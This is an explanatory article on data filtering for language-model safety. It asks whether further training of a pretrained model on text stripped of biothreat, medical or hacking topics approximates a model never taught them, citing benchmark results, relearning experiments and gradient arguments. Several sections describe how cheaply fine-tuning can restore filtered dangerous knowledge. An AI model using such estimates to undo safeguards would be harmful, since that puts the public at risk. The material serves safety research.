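# Approximating pretraining data filtering by continuing to train a model on filtered text

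## What is filtered continued pretraining, and what is it meant to replace?

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text from the corpus used to train a language model, so that the model never learns from it. The removed text may be about pathogens or software exploits, or it may be abusive. Filtering has to happen before training begins, so it requires training a model from scratch, which is expensive. Filtered continued pretraining is a proposed shortcut in which developers take a model already trained on the unfiltered corpus and train it further on text that excludes the unwanted topic. The shortcut is useful only to the extent that the resulting model resembles one never trained on that topic.

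### How developers make a base model

A language model starts as a neural network with random weights. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

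L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69; if it gives one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The model learns both grammar and virology this way, because knowing each lowers the loss on some of the text. Text missing from the corpus adds nothing to the sum, so its absence does not directly reinforce or remove what the model already knows.

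After each batch of text, an optimizer calculates which direction of change in the weights would lower the loss and moves them a small step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and developers vary it on a schedule. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the full schedule for a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights). The first stage ran for 119,209 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each, or 500 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate climbed to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 1% of steps, then fell along a cosine curve to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which let the network change a great deal early on and settle towards the end.

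A shorter stage followed, which developers call mid-training or annealing. It is the last part of base-model training, when the model trains on curated data while the learning rate falls. O'Brien and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for this stage. Half was fresh web text, and most of the rest was academic papers, encyclopedia articles, and worked questions and answers. They raised the learning rate again at the start, then lowered it to zero. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has not yet been trained as an assistant.

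Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on an existing base model with another large body of text. The original learning rate schedule ended at or near zero, so developers have to raise the learning rate again, which is called rewarming. They usually also mix in some of the original pretraining data, which is called replay, so that the model keeps its general abilities while it adapts to the new text. In a filtered continuation, the replayed data needs filtering too, or it will reintroduce the topic being filtered out. These are ordinary methods. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, describes a model built by continued pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images.

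### What a filter does

Researchers call the topic they want to remove the forget domain, and the data left after its removal the retain data. Separating the two means classifying hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues chose "biothreat proxy knowledge" as their forget domain, meaning virology and laboratory technique that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapons program would need. Their pipeline runs a filter that needs little compute on every document, then a more compute-intensive filter on only the documents the first one flags.

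The first stage is a keyword blocklist, which takes little compute. The team used a large language model to search 15,231 scientific papers from the forget domain for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, then ran a second pass to confirm that each term is relevant to biological risk. They kept the 6,178 terms for which at least 40% of occurrences in the labeled papers came from forget-domain papers. The 91.58% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training corpus. In a test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught belonged to the forget domain, which is unsurprising for a list with terms as broad as "bioinformatics".

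Flagged documents therefore go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled texts. It reads a long document in chunks and gives each chunk a probability of belonging to the forget domain. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the pipeline removes the whole document, so a 2% probability for one chunk is enough. At a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed under 1% of pretraining documents. The team also ran a stricter version that skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. In both versions, they replaced the removed documents by repeating text or substituting approved documents, so that filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens.

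Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used one small classifier, without a blocklist, to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for removing individual tokens, because a harmful passage may be only a few words long and deleting the whole document discards useful text. For continued pretraining, the choice of filter matters less than when in training it is applied.

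### The model that filtering would have produced

To find out what a filter does, researchers train at least two models from scratch that differ only in their data. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, with the same number of examples in each. The model trained on filtered data from the start is the never-taught model, and serves as the standard for genuine ignorance of the removed material.

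A filtered continuation is meant to approximate a model that was never taught the forget domain. It starts with a base model that has trained on that domain and continues pretraining on a corpus without it. Any such run needs a control, the unfiltered continuation, which gives the same base model the same amount of further training with the topic left in. Without that control, researchers couldn't tell whether a drop in the model's biology score came from the missing topic or from the rewarmed learning rate or change of corpus. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered continuations is the effect of leaving the topic out, and the gap between the filtered continuation and the never-taught model is the error of the approximation. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, along with checkpoints from the end of the 500-billion-token stage, so other researchers can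 measure both gaps without doing the from-scratch runs themselves.

A low test score, however, doesn't show whether knowledge is gone from a model's weights or only suppressed. Suppressed knowledge doesn't appear in normal use, but a clever prompt or a little more training can bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a 2023 remark by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning (a short course of further training on a narrow dataset) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that it leaves in place. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work by the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, gives the example that a model that never learned how bombs are built is of little use to somebody who wants to build one, even if it doesn't refuse to answer.

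One way to tell the two conditions apart is to teach the model the topic again and measure how long it takes to learn. If it learns much faster than a model that was never taught the topic, some of the knowledge was still there. The share of training saved is called the relearning savings. How much the distinction matters depends on who has the weights. A company that serves a model through its own interface can watch for attempts to extract suppressed knowledge. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, which may quickly undo the suppression.

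### Taking text out and putting text in

Training data can be changed by removing text, as filtering does (a subtractive intervention), or by adding text (an additive intervention). In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried both on writing about AI systems, to learn whether it affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. For the subtractive intervention, they used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI, including fiction about malevolent machines. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they trained a model from scratch on the rest. For the additive intervention, they generated synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well, and mixed these in at about 1% of the training tokens.

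They also tried the additive arm as a continuation, training a finished base model on one billion further tokens, half from synthetic documents and half replayed from mid-training. Even this late, the documents shifted the model's choices considerably. But they targeted a tendency to act in a certain way, whereas the biology filters target knowledge of facts. A simpler difference is that imitating an additive intervention means teaching the model something, while imitating a subtractive one means undoing something the model already learned, using text in which it never comes up.

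### What the shortcut saves

The attraction is the price. Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations or FLOPs, by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by a constant. The usual constant is 6. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 on their own runs, mainly because they saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. For one model, from the first step to the end of mid-training, that gives

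8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ parameters) × (5.5 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs.

The same formula gives about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations for a continuation of one billion tokens, the length Tice and colleagues used. The table also includes a continuation as long as the mid-training stage. Its last column uses the speed O'Brien and colleagues recorded on Nvidia's H100 processors, 558 trillion operations per second each.

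| Run of a 6.9B-parameter model | Tokens | FLOPs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training from scratch | 550 billion | 3.14 × 10²² | about 15,600 |
| Continuation as long as mid-training | 50 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | about 1,400 |
| Short continuation | 1 billion | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 28 |

The short continuation uses 1/550 of the compute of the full run, or 1/275 if the unfiltered control is included. On O'Brien and colleagues' cluster of 128 processors, the full run took about five days, and the short continuation would take around a quarter of an hour. Tice and colleagues put their runs at about 20,000 H100-hours each, and reduced the compute for their baseline by starting it from the unfiltered checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had released. A $476,000 compute contract covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*.

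The ratio is 550 billion tokens divided by one billion, or 550, whatever the size of the model. The saving is large only if the continuation is short. If forgetting a topic takes 50 billion tokens, the ratio falls to 11, and if it takes hundreds of billions, there is little reason not to retrain from scratch.

Filtering takes little compute compared with a full pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the whole process, from building the blocklist to classifying the flagged documents, used 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of training. It still occupied a cluster of 80 H100s for about a day and a half, which is some 2,900 GPU-hours if all of them were busy. Preparing the filter, before it had classified any of the corpus, took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly three times the compute needed to train on a billion tokens. Filtering can therefore take more compute than a short continuation,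 and someone planning one would do well to reuse an existing filter.

### Who would use it

Researchers outside the large companies have the most obvious reason to use continued pretraining, since it would let them start from a large model that somebody else has paid for. EleutherAI says the effect of filtering went unstudied for so long partly because pretraining is costly and laborious. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that his team's paper is one of only a handful from outside frontier companies to train language models from scratch. Cost also limits the experiments that do get done. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs with different random seeds, so they could not say how much their results would vary by chance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses medical knowledge as its forget domain because its team lacked the resources to train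 models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

Developers who do pretrain might want to use filtered continued pretraining to test filters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes data filtering as increasingly common among frontier developers, and a filter is hard to judge before a model has trained on its output. When Chen and colleagues scored candidate classifiers on synthetic documents, one made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they added a prompted classifier as a second check on their main filter, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A short continued pretraining run for each candidate filter could expose such a failure in a few dozen processor-hours. These runs would only have to rank the filters in the same order as full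 pretraining would, which is a much weaker requirement than producing real ignorance of the filtered material.

The hardest case is a developer who wants to remove something from a model that is already trained, because a new filter cannot change past pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists personal data and sexual content among the material filtered from that model's corpus, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future training. If one of those harms turned up in the finished model, the developer would have to either pretrain again or repair the existing model. Open models have to be repaired before publication because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) points out, release is irreversible.

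Moonshot faced something close to this in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of the company's existing model, Kimi K3. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training scaled up, and traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and in the reinforcement-learning tasks, where a model practices and receives rewards for success. It removed that material from both before the public release. On the company's own test of writing working exploits, a version without the removal solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. The comparison has a proper control, which is rare, but because Moonshot changed both the mid-training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks, it doesn't show how much of the 9.5-point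 difference came from the filtered text. The removal slowed the growth of the skill, but the released model was still far better at it than K3, which had scored 33.3% on the same test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

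## What does a model that was never taught the topic look like?

Researchers judge a filtered continuation against a model that was never taught the topic, so it only has to do as badly on the topic as that model does. Several teams have trained such models by leaving out text on biology, weapons, medicine, viral proteins or computer code. These models do worse on the missing topic, sometimes no better than guessing. But they still get a fair amount right that they weren't taught directly, and they often learn the topic quickly when they are later trained on the missing text.

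### How far the scores fall

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 to measure knowledge close to bioweapons work. One question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The team made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 cloze questions, in which the model never sees the options together. The team calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

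They trained one unfiltered model and four filtered ones, using either the keyword blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language understanding.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in mid-training | Multiple choice | Cloze | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
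| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

All four filtered models score within three points of one another on both biology tests, although the blocklist alone removes far more text than the other filters. With only one model per filter, differences that small could be due to chance. The drop in biology scores from the unfiltered model is much larger, while general scores barely differ.

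Chen and colleagues report a smaller drop. Filtering took their model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they call a 33% reduction. The percentage refers only to the part of the score above chance. Since guessing earns 25%, the unfiltered model had 8.7 points to lose, and the filtered model kept 5.8 of them:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on multiple choice and 105% on the cloze questions, where the filtered model scored just under chance. Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points on each accuracy. If those are standard errors, their reduction is 33%, plus or minus five or six points. Their unfiltered model was also weak on these questions, so any filter had little to remove.

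*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measures a filtered model's ignorance of medicine by how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical articles. The study trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, removing medical content while trying to keep neighboring biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needs about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute if the filter removed individual medical tokens, and about 1/30 if it removed whole documents. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a huge gap in compute can correspond to a moderate difference in loss. Still, the compute gap grew with model size for both filters, which means the larger models lost more by missing the medical text.

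Loss makes the token filter look more effective than it is, as the study acknowledges. The filter switched off the learning signal for medical tokens during training, so the model was never trained to produce them and would almost automatically have a high loss on them. The study therefore also trained its largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. On common health questions from the public, a judging model rated the token-filtered models' answers ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and four times less relevant and coherent. Document filtering had a milder effect here too.

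### Why multiple-choice scores alone mislead

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark. They stopped scaling up their training once the unfiltered model passed 50%, so a model could have earned most of that score without knowing the subject.

Dropping the guessable questions helps but doesn't solve the problem. The model with the strictest filter scored ten points above chance when it could compare the options, and at chance when it couldn't. General knowledge of biology probably lets a model rule out some wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues ran into this again when they tried to make a filtered model know even less. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the bioweapons-related papers so that the facts were wrong, then trained filtered models on the result. The scores often went up. False papers can't teach correct facts,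 so the team suspects that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions.

A score at chance is also a poor indicator of how close the model is to learning the topic. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training data for particular skills and restored it later in training. In 207 runs, the model scored near the floor when the data was restored. Comparing the scores of two such runs predicted which would learn the skill with less training 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure based on how well a model that has had the data performs at the same stage of general training was right for 85% of the pairs.

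A model that was never taught a topic but can still follow instructions should get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a score well below that is a sign that the model's ability to answer has been damaged. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, applied an unlearning method called RMU, which corrupts a model's internal representation of the unwanted topic, to a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 62.45% to 1.89%, and only 7.46% of its responses named one of the four options.

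### What a never-taught model still gets right

A model can sometimes guess facts it was never taught. The TOFU benchmark (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which Maini and colleagues published in 2024, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all of them and another, the retain model, on everything except the authors to be forgotten. The retain model is a small version of a never-taught model and takes little compute to train. Kim and colleagues asked both models about the authors to be forgotten, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response revealed removed information that wasn't already clear from the question. The model trained on everything did so 98.25% of the time, and the retain model did so 23.75% of the time, although it had never seen the answers.

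One question is how an author from Baku drew inspiration from the city. The removed answer cites its rich culture, history and bustling life. The retain model's answer was its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which almost anyone would say about a capital city. Kim and colleagues attribute such leaks to regularities in the rest of the data, though lenient grading would also raise the figure. When they reworded the questions to leave out names and other identifying details, the rate was 3.60% for the retain model and 15.60% for the fully trained one. So on the direct questions, a filtered continuation that still revealed one answer in four would meet the standard set by the retain model.

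Chess gives a clearer picture, because a program can verify every move. Marosi and Antal trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. They trained some of these, the filtered models, only on games in which nobody gave check, then showed them positions in which the king was under attack. The filtered models put 45–52% of their probability on legal moves, compared with 85–91% for models trained on ordinary games, so they had largely missed the rule that a player must deal with a check. But when the researchers looked only at legal replies, the filtered models' top choice matched the move actually played in 65–68% of positions, compared with 68–71% for the ordinary models. Games without checks had therefore taught the filtered models most of what makes one legal reply better than another.

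Marosi and Antal turned this into a formula. Let f be the share of the topic's training examples that the model keeps, so that f = 1 for an unfiltered model and 0 for one that gets none. Let τ (tau) stand for how much the rest of the corpus teaches about the topic, relative to what the topic's own examples add. The odds of a right answer, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, then change by the ratio

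odds with a share f kept / odds with everything kept = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

In the chess models, τ was about 0.15 early in training and 0.015 later, when the models were much better at chess in general. With f = 0, the formula gives a never-taught model about 13% of an ordinary model's odds of a legal escape in a single position early on, and 1.5% later. Both models were improving, but the ordinary model, which had the right examples, improved much faster. That would explain why filtering has more effect on larger models, which get further in training.

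The formula also predicts that if 3% of the examples slip through the filter late in training, the odds rise from 1.5% to about 4.4% of the ordinary model's. Its predictions were close for checks in chess and fairly good for a 7-billion-parameter language model's recall of capital cities. They were less accurate for most of the other skills tested unless extra parameters were fitted. Leaks seem to matter in ordinary text too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents with occasional bits of French, could still produce basic French when given a suitable prompt.

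Never-taught models can also use information given to them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the removed papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract along with the question. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights but left them able to read a biology paper.

### How quickly the topic comes back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text that had been filtered out. They made two passes through 24,453 papers, taking about 10,000 steps over 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted attacks of up to that length, whereas earlier defenses added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred steps. The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good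 training text to be a bigger obstacle for attackers. Li and colleagues had reported spending over $200,000 to build the WMDP datasets and tests.

Filtering protects much less when the missing data is easy to get. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, with and without viral proteins. These models read proteins as strings of amino acids and learn by filling in hidden ones. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. Even so, the filtered models learned something about viruses from the proteins of other organisms. Scaling from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, a little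 over a third as much.

Then the team trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until each matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive recovery, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost between $47 and $79. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took at most about 0.4% of the model's pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most sequences are public. They trained only one model per size and filter, so differences between neighboring sizes are uncertain, but the cost of recovery rose steeply with size.

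They also estimate that somebody could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100. From the GPU time O'Brien and colleagues reported, they calculate that one fine-tuning run would cost about $50. That is a reasonable estimate of the attack's cost, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant to attacks of that length, so it isn't clear that $50 or even $100 would be enough to fully undo the filter.

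The two studies of scale differ on whether larger models recover more easily. According to Marosi and Antal, restoring the models in the medical study took less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining, and that share shrank as models grew. In the protein study, the share grew with model size. Part of the explanation may be that the medical study gave its larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. The same number of recovery tokens is a smaller share of a larger pretraining run.

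Marosi and Antal's experiment with the programming language Rust comes closest to simply reversing filtering. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus from which they had removed about 97% of the Rust text, then continued training it on the unfiltered corpus. Before the continued training, the filtered model correctly predicted 52% of the tokens that require knowledge of Rust, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. They compared how long the filtered model then took to reach 76% with how long the unfiltered model had taken from the start of its training.

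| Share of the gap closed | Tokens after Rust returned | Tokens the unfiltered model needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.20 billion | 3.4% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.59 billion | 13% |

Rust made up about 0.2% of the corpus, so the first 9.4 million tokens contained about 21,000 tokens of it. A large part of the reason the model needed so little is that 3% of the Rust had slipped through the filter. The model had already read about 259,000 Rust tokens before the return. Counting those, it had used 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when it closed half the gap. Smaller models better show the effect of a complete filter. Marosi and Antal removed every document they had labeled as Rust, Chinese or astronomy from the training of twelve models with 20 to 300 million parameters. Eleven of them closed half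 the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the domain text that an unfiltered model had needed.

The ability to write working Rust took longer to return. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's attempts at small programming tasks compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 63 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting Rust terms, but its compile rate was still about 17%. After 500 million tokens, its compile rate was 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model trained on the same extra text. Measuring only how well the filtered model predicted Rust terms would therefore have overstated its early progress in writing Rust.

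A model might quickly learn a topic that was withheld and then returned just because it has become good at learning in general. Marosi and Antal ruled this out as the whole explanation. They taught the 7-billion-parameter model to name countries' capitals after withholding the answers, and separately taught it a false list with the capitals shuffled among the countries. By the end of the model's training, the false list took twelve times as many tokens to learn as the true one, though the two were about equally hard for a model starting from scratch. The model must have learned something about the real capitals from the surrounding text, which stayed in its training data throughout. Chess models that had learned a skill and then lost it relearned it with between a fifth and a twentieth of the tokens needed by models that had never been taught it.

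These results are hard to reconcile with the biology models' resistance to 305 million tokens of training on concentrated biology. But the experiments differ in several ways. Marosi and Antal returned the Rust text at the full pretraining learning rate of 2.65 × 10⁻⁴, about thirteen times the rate O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Their 7-billion-parameter model had trained on only about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the biology models. They also tested how well the model predicted the next term in a Rust file, whereas the biology models had to answer questions about virology. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, so the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is better read as a result for one kind of attack than as a general property of models that were never taught a topic.

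### The four models a fair test needs

Testing the shortcut requires four models of the same architecture and size: the original base model, a copy trained further on unfiltered text, a copy trained further on filtered text, and a model that was never taught the topic. The two copies should be trained further for the same number of tokens at the same learning rate.

The never-taught model should train on as many tokens as the original model and its continuation combined. If the original trained on 500 billion tokens and each continuation adds 50 billion, the never-taught model gets 550 billion. With fewer, it would be worse at language in general, and some of its poor performance on the topic would come from too little training. It should also follow the same learning rate schedule, including the rewarming, and its corpus and the continuation's should go through the same filter. Otherwise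 the comparison would confuse the effect of continued training with differences between the filters.

Models matched on training tokens may still differ in other abilities, because rewarming can damage abilities unrelated to the topic. Marosi and Antal deal with a similar problem by comparing models that have the same background loss, which is the loss on held-out text outside the withheld skill. A test of filtered continuation could report comparisons at matched tokens and at matched background loss.

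For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have already released three of the four models, if mid-training counts as the continuation. The missing model would be trained on unfiltered data in the main stage and filtered data in mid-training. Training it would take about 1,400 H100-hours.

### The removal fraction

The results of such a test fit into a single number, the removal fraction, which gives the share of the full effect of filtering that the continuation achieves. It uses the loss on held-out text from the forget domain, where higher means more ignorant:

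R = (filtered continuation − unfiltered continuation) / (never-taught − unfiltered continuation)

The losses in this example are invented.

| Model | Training text | Forget-domain loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unfiltered | 2.42 |
| Unfiltered continuation | Unfiltered, then more unfiltered | 2.38 |
| Filtered continuation | Unfiltered, then filtered | 2.46 |
| Never-taught | Filtered throughout | 2.90 |

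Leaving the topic out of the continuation raised the loss by 0.08 over the control. Leaving it out from the beginning would have raised it by 0.52. So

R = (2.46 − 2.38) / (2.90 − 2.38) = 0.08 / 0.52 ≈ 0.15

and the shortcut has achieved about 15% of the effect of filtering. Without the control, a researcher would have compared the filtered continuation with the original, found a rise of 0.04 out of a possible 0.48, and concluded that it was 8%. The error could go the other way as well. If rewarming had raised both continuations' losses, the same comparison would have credited the filter with damage that any further training would have done.

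An R of 0 means that removing the topic from the continuation made no difference, and an R of 1 means that the continuation predicts forget-domain text as badly as the never-taught model does. Values above 1 are suspicious for the same reason as multiple-choice scores far below chance. Reports of R should include the loss on retain data, because training that harms the model overall will also raise the forget-domain loss.

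R is imprecise when the gap it divides by is small. With a gap of 2.9 points, like that between the accuracies of Chen and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, a filtered continuation that scored one point below its control would give an R of 0.34. But if each of the three accuracies has an independent standard error of 0.4 points, the standard error of R is about 0.17, so the true value could easily be 50% lower or higher. Loss can reveal much smaller effects because it averages over every token in a large body of text. Maiwald and colleagues found that, in the 650-million-parameter protein models, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 and changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.006.

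Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows about the topic. Much of it comes from ordinary words that any model predicts well, and the Rust experiment shows that a model can recover a topic's vocabulary well before it can do anything useful with it. It would make sense to also calculate R from cloze questions or practical tasks, provided the never-taught model scores far enough below the control to give a usable gap. Even an R of 1 on every test wouldn't rule out suppressed knowledge, which retraining might still expose.

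## Why does training on text without a topic leave most of the topic in place?

When a model continues training on filtered text, its knowledge of the forget domain can change only as a side effect of learning to predict other text. The arithmetic of a single training step shows why this effect is usually small.

### One training step

Let L_f be the loss on forget-domain text and L_r the loss on retain data. Each has a gradient, g_f or g_r, which is a list with one number per weight showing how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A step on retain data moves the weights by −η g_r, where η (eta) is the learning rate. If the step is small, the forget-domain loss changes by

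ΔL_f ≈ −η (g_f · g_r)

The dot product g_f · g_r multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), a paper on machine unlearning (removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model), uses it to explain why training on retain data only sometimes causes forgetting. If the dot product is positive, a training step on retain data improves the model on both kinds of text, as when a page on cell biology makes it slightly better at virology. If it is negative, the step improves the model on retain data but makes it worse at the forget domain. If the two kinds of text depend on different weights, the dot product is zero and the step doesn't affect performance on the forget domain.

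Suppose that a share p of the original corpus was about the forget domain, and that pretraining reached the exact minimum of the combined loss, p L_f + (1 − p) L_r. The combined gradient is zero there, so

p g_f + (1 − p) g_r = 0, which gives g_r = −[p / (1 − p)] g_f

The two gradients point in opposite directions because pretraining has already made every small change that would help both kinds of text. Substituting this into the first formula gives

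ΔL_f ≈ η · [p / (1 − p)] · |g_f|²

Leaving the topic out therefore causes forgetting, but slowly. One step of gradient ascent on forget-domain text would raise the loss on that text by η|g_f|². A filtered step raises the loss by only p / (1 − p) times that amount. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of documents. If those documents also made up 8.42% of the text, the ratio is 0.0842 / 0.9158, or about 0.09. For a topic that fills 1% of the corpus, it is about 0.01.

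Forgetting of this kind also has a limit, as a model with a single weight w shows. Let the retain loss be ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the forget loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. With p = 0.084, pretraining settles at w = 0.084, where the forget loss is 0.42. Filtered training moves the weight to 0, and the forget loss rises to 0.50. A model never trained on the forget data would also end up at 0, so the removal fraction R is 1 and the shortcut has worked perfectly. But there was little to remove, because the retain data had already kept the weight close to 0 during pretraining.

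### Where the idealization fails

Real pretraining stops before it reaches a minimum, so some changes would still help both kinds of text, and the dot product of their gradients could be positive. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) compared the gradients of the forgetting and retaining tasks under several unlearning methods and found that they pointed in opposing directions on average under every method. The forgetting task is normally to raise the loss on the forget domain. If that was the task here, then ordinary training on the retain data was lowering that loss, which is the reverse of what would happen at an exact minimum. However, these methods were damaging the model's knowledge of the topic during the measurements, and training on related text may have just been repairing the damage. The dot product could therefore have either sign when training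 on filtered text begins.

Gradients are also noisy, since each batch is a small sample of the corpus, and the formula ignores curvature, meaning how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analyze what happens near an optimum, where the gradient is roughly the curvature times the distance from the optimum. The method they study raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss at the same time. Setting the first part to zero turns it into a filtered continuation. Ignoring noise, each step then multiplies the model's distance from the optimum, along a given direction, by

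1 − ηh

where h is the curvature of the retain loss in that direction. If h is zero, the retain data has no effect and the model stays where it is. If ηh is between 0 and 2, the distance shrinks and the model returns to the optimum. Above 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the model moves away.

A high enough learning rate can therefore push a model out of its old state, but it first moves the model along the directions where the retain loss is most sensitive, so general abilities would degrade along with knowledge of the topic, or before it. Chang and Khanna also assume that each training example has a gradient of zero at the optimum, which isn't true of language models, because even a perfect model can't predict every next word.

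### Knowledge that the other text never touches

In the single-weight model, fitting the topic conflicted with fitting everything else. Much of what a model knows about a topic doesn't conflict with anything else, and a model with two weights shows what happens to that knowledge. It multiplies each weight by one feature of the input and adds the results. The first feature can be thought of as general biology and the second as virology. The retain example has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 2, and the forget example has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 5. The weights (2, 3) fit both examples exactly.

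With a squared-error loss, training changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature. Further training on the retain example alone moves neither weight, because the error on that example is already zero. The example's second feature is also zero, so the second weight would not move even if there were an error. If a disturbance pushed the first weight to 2.5, training would bring it back to 2 and leave the second at 3. However long this training continues, the model still outputs 5 on the forget example.

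A never-taught model starts with the weights (0, 0). Training on the retain example raises the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at 0, so its answer to the forget example is 2. Its squared error is 9, while the filtered and unfiltered continuations both have an error of 0, and

R = (0 − 0) / (9 − 0) = 0

Continued training on filtered text has completely failed to reproduce the effect of filtering the pretraining data. Performance on the retain data doesn't show this failure, because the model trained this way and the model that was never taught the topic both fit that data perfectly.

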